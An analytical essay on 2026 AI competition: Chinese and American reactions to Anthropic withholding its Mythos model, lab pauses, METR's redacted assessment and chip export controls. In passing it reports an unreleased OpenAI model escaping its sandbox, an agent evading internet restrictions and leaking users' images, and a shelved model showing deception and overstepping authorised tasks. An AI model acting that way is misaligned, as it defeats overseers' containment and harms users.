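The best evidence that Mythos made anyone speed up concerns DeepSeek. For three years the company had relied on the wealth of its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In June 2026 it completed a funding round of 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), the largest first round by any Chinese start-up. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information, a technology news site, that the Mythos announcement had prompted him to raise money. Their account, if accurate, is rare evidence that an Anthropic announcement changed a Chinese company's plans.

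The dates fit, since the first report of talks with investors in The Information's *Recent Articles about Deepseek* appears on 17 April, ten days after the announcement. If DeepSeek was going to seek money at some point in 2026 anyway, and the news was equally likely to break on any day, the chance of its breaking in those ten days would be 10 in 365, or about 3%. But coincidence is more plausible than that figure suggests, because American laboratories produce important news so often that people looking back on a decision can usually find some that fits. Ten days is also a short time to decide to raise money and open talks, so Liang may already have been considering it.

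Commentators at the time gave other reasons for the fundraising. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, cited an industry insider who thought DeepSeek wanted to keep its best staff. Outside investors would put a price on employees' share options and help them cash in. DeepSeek had turned down several earlier offers of investment, and on this account the change came "too late", which implies that the retention problem predated Mythos. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Rumored to Raise USD 300 Million* (2026) mentioned the soaring cost of compute and the competition for talent.

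The size of the round is also mixed evidence. In April DeepSeek reportedly wanted at least $300 million, which was enough to price share options but modest for a company frightened into a race. By June it had raised about 25 times as much, far more than it needed to price the options. Investors' enthusiasm may explain some of the growth, since the reported valuation rose from $10 billion to more than $50 billion in the same two months.

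Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek wanted still more money for an ambitious expansion, including more compute. Its first-round backers included the technology company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund. According to the newsletter The Low Down, Liang supplied 40% of that round himself, so other investors supplied only about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion).

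In July DeepSeek suspended a second funding round of at least 10 billion yuan, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. A founder who believed he was in a desperate race might have taken the money anyway. More money would also speed up DeepSeek's work only if the company could buy chips with it, which American export controls make difficult. Mythos probably helped Liang decide when to raise money, and perhaps how much, but rising costs would have pushed DeepSeek towards investors eventually.

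### Z.ai's answer

Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?* reports an exchange on X between Elon Musk and Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Musk guessed that China would produce a rival to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's commercial flagship, in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". This was less definite than the promise Z.ai is reputed to have made, of an equal to Anthropic's best model by the end of 2026. Tang was predicting what China would do, and the exchange was about Fable 5, not the withheld model, Mythos. The two models are closely related. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe Mythos 5, the later version of Mythos, as Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

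Z.ai began from some way back. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its June model, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, the February model that Mythos had so clearly outdone. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published a comparison with Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
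| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, where Epoch AI had seen the major advance. Extra time did not help it close the gap. It finished 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours and 53% as many in six.

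Whether Tang's prediction came true depends on the measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, rather than a Z.ai model, may already have passed Fable 5 in general ability. Raschka's figures imply that no public closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before about 1 September. Fable 5 had come out by mid-June, so if his comparison included it, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on that index. GLM-5.3 was still worse at exploiting flaws than Mythos had been in August, but Z.ai was continuing to develop its models. In November it released GLM-5.4, which TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) describes as stronger at coding and able to interpret images. Yicai's *AI进化速递* (2026) (roughly, "AI evolution express") reported that a much larger model, with three trillion parameters, might follow in December.

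Z.ai responded to Mythos partly by accelerating and partly by imitating Anthropic. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws better, whereas Anthropic's model had picked up the skill as a by-product. But Z.ai also delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, called the plan a kind of "'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics". He told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

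Z.ai imitated Anthropic and OpenAI only in part. Those two companies require organisations to register before using the most capable versions of their models for this work, and they keep that rule in place. Z.ai restricted its weights only temporarily, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, and admitted that it could not control what people did with the model once they had downloaded it.

Z.ai may have hurried for commercial reasons as well as out of fear. Withholding a model leaves customers unserved, and a rival may speed up to serve them. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers needed strong defensive tools as much as a few large companies did. For example, when the American start-up Hugging Face investigated a break-in, the safeguards on American models blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai and another Chinese company, 360, were both selling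 a substitute for Mythos, which most of the world could not buy. 360 had already claimed in June that its flaw-finding system equalled Mythos.

### Capability, disclosure and refusal

Three causes of the Chinese reactions arrived together on 7 April: a new capability, Anthropic's disclosure of it, and Anthropic's refusal to give most of the world access. Only the disclosure and the refusal were choices about safety, so a critic of precautions has to blame those.

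The fear of an offensive weapon comes mostly from what the model could do. Chinese officials would have had reason to worry about any American model with Mythos's capabilities, whoever was allowed to use it. The account of Liang's change of heart also centres on how powerful the model was, or at least how powerful Anthropic said it was.

Disclosure determined when people reacted. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement, and news of DeepSeek's talks came ten days after it. Disclosure also determined how precisely people reacted, because every other laboratory could see from the test results which skill to work on and what score to beat.

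The refusal led to the IDC analysts' complaint, the request in Singapore, the question about normal purposes and Founder Park's fear for the laggards. Yet much of the refusal had nothing to do with safety testing, because Anthropic did not officially offer any Claude model in China. Chinese companies would have been shut out of a general release too, except through unofficial routes.

### Had Anthropic released the model, or kept it secret

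Anthropic had at least three alternatives, and the reactions to what it did give some idea of how each would have gone.

| Choice | What rivals would have learned | Likely response in China | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to the public | The full capability, from testing it | Less resentment, easier distillation, as much reason to catch up | Attackers get the model before the repairs exist |
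| Announce it and restrict access (the actual choice) | The capability, from test results, and their own exclusion | Respect, grievance, some acceleration | Selected organisations start early |
| Restrict access without an announcement | Rumours, and an odd surge of repairs | Little at first, then suspicion | The same organisations start early, but nobody else prepares |
| Tell nobody outside the company | Nothing, until a leak | Nothing, until a leak | Nobody starts early |

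A general release of Mythos would not have ended the competition. Tang and Musk were arguing about Fable 5, which Anthropic had put on sale, and in Zeng's history of the AI race, the public launch of ChatGPT first alarmed Chinese leaders. Release would have removed some of the mystery and given Chinese laboratories a model to learn from, so DeepSeek might have felt less need for a large research budget of its own. But it would also have given attackers access to Mythos while almost every flaw it had found was still unfixed.

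Anthropic would probably have failed to keep Mythos secret. Documents leaked through Fortune had revealed that the company was planning a tier of models larger than its existing ones, and in late March it accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code from one of its products. Even if the partners had worked in silence, their repairs would have appeared in widely used software. A Chinese engineer who noticed serious bugs disappearing from one program after another would have been in Flerov's position. He would have known that somebody was hiding a powerful tool, but without a system card he would not have known how powerful it was or what it was for.

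Disclosure looks better in this comparison, though Anthropic could have softened the refusal that went with it. It could have searched Chinese-made software for flaws and reported them to the companies responsible, as it does for open-source programs. That would have met part of the IDC analysts' complaint without giving anyone the model. Anthropic could also have left out the passage about a decisive lead, which did not help fix any software and let suspicious readers see that lead as the motive for everything else.

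### Was it a spiral?

Chinese observers noticed the measure. Commentators were writing about it by the next day, a think tank asked for access, and officials were still discussing the model in August.

Some Chinese observers saw the withheld model as a threat sooner than others. Most of the technologists whom ChinaTalk translated in April thought the model was powerful but did not conclude that Anthropic meant them harm. The IDC analysts saw a material threat from the start, and by August officials did too. Engineers also became more hostile. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu feared that Anthropic would control the most advanced AI forever. Anthropic's decision to keep its best model for selected partners encouraged that fear, but so did Amodei's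 support for export controls and his statements about China, which Zhang treats as a large part of the explanation.

The evidence that Mythos changed what anyone did comes largely from DeepSeek, and it is moderate. Three anonymous sources say the company changed its plans, and the dates support their account, but DeepSeek had other reasons to raise money. Z.ai's decision to train for cybersecurity is weaker evidence, because a laboratory that sells coding models would have wanted that skill anyway. The Chinese government had drawn up a list but had not used it as of late August.

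In this case a precaution helped to provoke a rival, but nobody has shown that the rival's response led to further precautions. By August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models, and OpenAI's president had publicly warned about such models after GLM-5.3 came out. Both were reacting to Chinese capability, while Washington threatened sanctions over suspected theft. Nothing links a later American precaution to DeepSeek's fundraising.

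The same shock may also have pushed the two governments towards talking. On 31 August Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials expected to hold talks on AI before Xi's visit. An AI that can break into almost any system endangers both countries if criminals obtain something like it, and in RAND's model of the race a larger shared danger makes each side more willing to hold back. But the summit alone could explain the preparatory talks. The evidence that Mythos revived the dialogue is more circumstantial than the evidence that it led DeepSeek to seek investors, which at least three people say it did. Mythos could have had both effects, because Liang can raise money for more chips without agreeing with Beijing about what an American announcement means.

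## How competing American labs read one another's precautions

American AI companies have less to fear from one another than rival countries do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can take customers, staff, investors and influence over the technology's development from each other, but a company can usually win these back, whereas a conquered country may never recover. The companies also know more about each other than rival governments know about each other, because they can pay to use each other's models and hire each other's engineers. They don't meet Tang's strict definition of a security dilemma, because they have a government above them that could enforce an agreement.

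Like rival states, American labs are uncertain about one another, since nobody outside a lab knows what its unreleased models can do or whether it will keep a promise to slow down. They also face the same stag hunt problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. If AI begins to build its own successors, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and a company's fear of its rivals would then be closer to a state's.

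Caution can also win business, which has no real counterpart in an arms race. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on competitors copying practices that attract recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about these practices, because anyone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever the company is known for. That mistake would usually make the competitors safer. But Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's effort to stay in front encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

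### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a version less than a tenth that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported that the company had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated the model. The start-up Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI followed OpenAI in staging their releases, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his version after talking to OpenAI. But two days after the follow-up appeared, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-size replica that had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could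 do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model probably made it a more attractive target for replication, but OpenAI had also published a paper on it, and researchers often copy successful work. The replicators do not seem to have been afraid of OpenAI, and many critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The replicas did not lead to further precautions either. By the time OpenAI released the full model, a replica was already available, and OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

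Anthropic held back its first Claude, but competitors could hardly see this restraint. According to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the model in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". Anthropic put Claude on public sale in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

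Because Anthropic kept quiet about holding back Claude, the decision could neither provoke its rivals nor persuade them to wait. If releasing Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT, holding it back postponed that rush by a few months at most, because OpenAI was close behind. In a close race, a laboratory that holds back a product delays a rush only until another laboratory launches one. The episode also gave competitors a reason to doubt that waiting is worthwhile, though nobody knows whether an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT.

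OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes "acceleration risk", the danger that a launch would speed up the field and lower safety standards. The company had asked forecasters how to reduce this risk, and their recommendations included waiting another six months and publicising the model less. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra wait, and warned in the system card that publicising a model less has limited effect when a new ability is easy for the public to use.

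### OpenAI's answer to Mythos

After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI also restricted access to its own security models. In a podcast that month, Altman called the approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, and offered it only to users it had vetted. It later restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber as well, offering it first to organisations that defend critical systems.

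Anthropic gave access to a few dozen partners it chose itself, while OpenAI wanted to let thousands of defenders apply for it and prove who they were. OpenAI's approach was partly a commercial attack, since it offered an alternative to security teams that Anthropic had left out.

It is harder to show that Mythos changed what OpenAI built. OpenAI had started its programme of vetted access for security work in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after the announcement, which is very little time to prepare a new model. Mythos may have brought that launch forward. The two companies may also have chosen similar restrictions simply because both had models that could help attackers and neither wanted the blame for an attack. OpenAI dismissed Anthropic's warning in public but treated its own models as though the danger were real, so a competitor's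 public statements are a poor guide to what it believes.

### Clauses about careless competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for a competitor that takes fewer precautions than they do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

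The reasoning is about marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack, and a competitor's unguarded model already helps 90 of them. If OpenAI removed its safeguards, its model would help at most 10 more, compared with up to 100 if the competitor's model didn't exist.

The requirement to stay more protective limits how far companies can lower their safeguards in response to one another under a clause like this. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at level 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a model at level 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If the competitor had the same clause, it could not respond by dropping further, because it would have to stay above 4. The least careful developer's safeguards therefore set the limit on how far the others may lower theirs. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 is close to the kind of release the clause describes.

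Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped this as a unilateral promise, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Time reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A competitor that knows this rule might read any long delay as a claim to be ahead.

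Visible precautions become more valuable when a lab's rules let it relax its safeguards because a competitor lacks them. OpenAI cannot cite a dangerous Anthropic model as a reason to relax if everyone can see that Anthropic guards it well. A competitor may wrongly conclude that secret safeguards are missing. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first is meant to prevent that mistake, but confirmation will be difficult if the other company shares little.

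### What METR could not publish

The evidence that lets outsiders judge a risk can also help a competitor build its next model. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

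METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

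Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

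The explanation is plausible. If Anthropic has found better ways to use AI in research, a detailed account of them would be close to a set of instructions. But competitors can still learn from the conclusions Anthropic left in that it has roughly doubled its pace, that AI probably did most of the work, and that there are secrets worth finding. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous. Publishing the methods too would let competitors catch up instead of taking risks, but it would also speed up labs that take fewer precautions, including foreign ones.

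A company hiding something embarrassing could explain its redactions the same way as one protecting a real secret. METR reduced this problem by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers who trust METR therefore have a reason to trust its conclusions without seeing the data. METR's own staff found the evidence difficult, since much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

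Anthropic's August risk report shows why outside access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that it had exceeded that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing the franker wording would have revealed a little about Anthropic's pace to a competitor and nothing about its methods, so protecting secrets is a weak reason for leaving it out.

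Publishing a number with too little explanation can mislead people in the other direction. The Mythos system card included a staff survey suggesting that the model made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded that such a gain, if real, would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. The post asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people spent answering, or to say if it did not consider the survey meaningful. A competitor that believed the figure could have concluded that Anthropic was further ahead than it was. Publishing the survey question would have corrected that impression without helping anyone train a model.

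### Anthropic's delay in November

When Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay on 30 November, he also announced other restraints. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It was also pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

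Forecasters expect these steps to have very different effects. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated how long they would delay dangerous capabilities and other milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
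| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

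The training delay has so little effect in the model because it happens only once and research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait applies to every new AI model, so its effects add up, although researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is a little too low. The two sets of figures are not independent, and both depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

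A competitor that accepted these estimates would see little to fear or exploit in the training delay. Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had interpreted Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h. After the November essay, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

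Investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do much harm either. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. The rise makes the delay a less convincing costly signal, because Anthropic's owners appeared to gain from it. It may also make the delay easier to copy, since a competitor's board has less reason to fear that investors will punish caution.

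### Did anyone follow?

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) (roughly, "After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for the brakes on AI development"), which relays a TechCrunch report, the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and companies would have to show that their safeguards matched their models' abilities. Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards partly so that careful companies would not lose out to others.

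OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for restraint but did not announce a matching delay, and its proposal did not address enforcement or the role of government. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that this measure is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from models that reason step by step. Companies would struggle to keep to a shared limit if they could not agree on when one of them had reached it.

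However, OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In its November post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable model in September, and said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It is unclear whether this pause was part of the same slowdown. TechCrunch linked it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access and leaked users' images.

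It is hard to credit Anthropic with OpenAI's August pause, because the pause came before Amodei's first public call to slow down and OpenAI's own incidents gave it enough reason to stop. Anthropic more visibly influenced how the companies submit to outside checks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Altman also raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with competitors. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was then so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A sceptical competitor could have suspected that OpenAI wanted everyone to slow down because it was having trouble keeping up.

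OpenAI had completed GPT-6.1 Astra before shelving it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company cancelled a release planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Anthropic, by contrast, said no incident had prompted its training delay.

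Anthropic's delay came before training, so it revealed nothing to competitors about what the next model could do. OpenAI's announcement revealed a defect, which might make competitors check their own models for the same behaviour or try to win over customers who had been waiting for OpenAI's new model. Competitors could do either without believing that OpenAI has something powerful.

Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index after OpenAI shelved its model, when Claude Fable 5.2 broke an October tie between the two companies. But Anthropic had probably been working on Fable 5.2 well before OpenAI cancelled its own release, so the timing is poor evidence that Anthropic took advantage of the cancellation. OpenAI also recovered quickly, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By 5 December no competitor was known to have changed its training schedule because of Anthropic's delay, although five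 days is too short to expect such a large decision to become public.

Agreeing on a joint slowdown is harder than announcing one's own. Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. Competition law is another obstacle, because a private agreement to produce less can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Amodei has asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. Without one, they have to rely heavily on public essays, which customers, investors and foreign governments also read.

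## Chip export controls and China's responses

No authority stands above the United States and China in the way the US government stands above American AI companies. The main US AI precaution towards China is its export controls, which have limited the chips that Chinese companies can get since October 2022. Because the controls take resources away, a Chinese response to them is weaker evidence that China misread a precaution than a response to a withheld model would be. Critics also accuse the controls, more than any other precaution, of speeding up the race.

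### What the controls restrict

The US rules of October 2022 covered the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. They also applied to foreign products that depend on American technology. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review that opposes the controls, says they drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will.

Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for China, and in 2023 the US Commerce Department changed its thresholds to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running finished ones. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, though not Nvidia's best.

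In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and new controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it, including the export category for weights.

The same November rule requires licences for chips that serve Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Sites that work together count as one, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to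 get a licence. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule.

### Defence or containment

American officials and supporters of the controls give three main reasons for them. The first is military. Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, says the Chinese army already buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The second is to keep a lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The third is to allow time for safety work, because a developer with a rival close behind has less time to test its models.

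*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the export controls mainly target advanced AI, and that they restrict chips because chips are the part of AI a government can restrict. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and experts estimate that training a model in 2030 could take millions.

China describes the same rules as an attack on its development. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the November rule by accusing the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries". The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said Washington had stretched the idea of national security too far, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on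 remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Both descriptions can be accurate, because one concerns the purpose of the chip controls and the other their method. If the US government fears what a Chinese government could do with advanced AI, the controls protect the United States by harming Chinese companies, which get fewer chips. A Chinese official could fully accept the American explanation and still conclude that the United States intends to keep China behind. Chip controls differ in this way from a fort or a security test, which a rival can in principle inspect and find harmless to itself.

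### Retaliation and truce

Several of the moves on each side follow one another closely:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 December 2024 | Restricts more chipmaking machines and Chinese chip companies | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day later |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, then stops H20 sales | Answers the tariffs by requiring licences for seven rare earths |
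| July 2025 | Agrees to let H20 sales resume | Summons Nvidia over alleged back doors |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its export blacklist to the listed companies' subsidiaries | Announces far broader rare-earth controls ten days later |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule | Suspends the October controls and the gallium ban |
| December 2025 | Says Nvidia may sell the H200 | Restricts purchases of it |
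| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips | Threatens countermeasures, but extends both suspensions into January |

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes the controls of October 2025 as China's broadest so far. They added five elements to the seven that already needed licences, and for the first time they covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Washington had long claimed the same kind of authority over foreign-made goods under its chip rules, and China in effect copied that method for a material that the United States could not easily replace.

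China's retaliatory controls did not bring its data centres any more chips, but they seem to have made Washington more careful. After the two presidents met in South Korea, each side suspended some of its controls for a year. The following month the American government paused plans to impose sanctions on China for a huge intrusion into telephone networks, partly because officials feared endangering the trade deal, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. Trump also allowed H200 sales that month. This looks more like the deterrence model than the spiral model, because China threatened serious harm and the United States backed off.

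The truce has survived the November 2026 rule so far. A week before Washington issued the rule, China extended its pause on new rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). On the day the rule took effect, Trump and President Xi held hands and hugged briefly at a meeting in Shenzhen, but they left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China reportedly extended its suspension of the curbs on gallium and similar materials to 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). Such short extensions let Beijing retaliate within weeks. The April 2025 licence requirements for the first seven rare earths,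 some of them essential for the magnets in missiles and electric cars, have stayed in force throughout.

### The dispute over chip tracking

Export controls on chips encourage smuggling, and the obvious remedy is to find out where the chips are. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to include location verification.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. This method does not require the ability to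 read a customer's data or switch the chip off.

But some American politicians wanted that power too. In the spring of 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist, was preparing a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without the proper licence. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches and argued that building them in would help hackers.

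Nobody has published evidence that the H20 contained any such function. The Chinese regulator suspected existing chips because of a proposal for future ones, but its concern had some basis, since an American legislator was working on a remote lock. A buyer who expects that a foreign government may one day be able to disable its data centres has good reason to look for another supplier before the law passes.

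Chinese officials may also have used the back-door allegation to protect Huawei's market, whether or not they believed it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said in July that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to make its developers addicted to American technology, while keeping the best ones back. The summons came as Nvidia was about to return to the Chinese market, when these officials most needed an argument against its chips.

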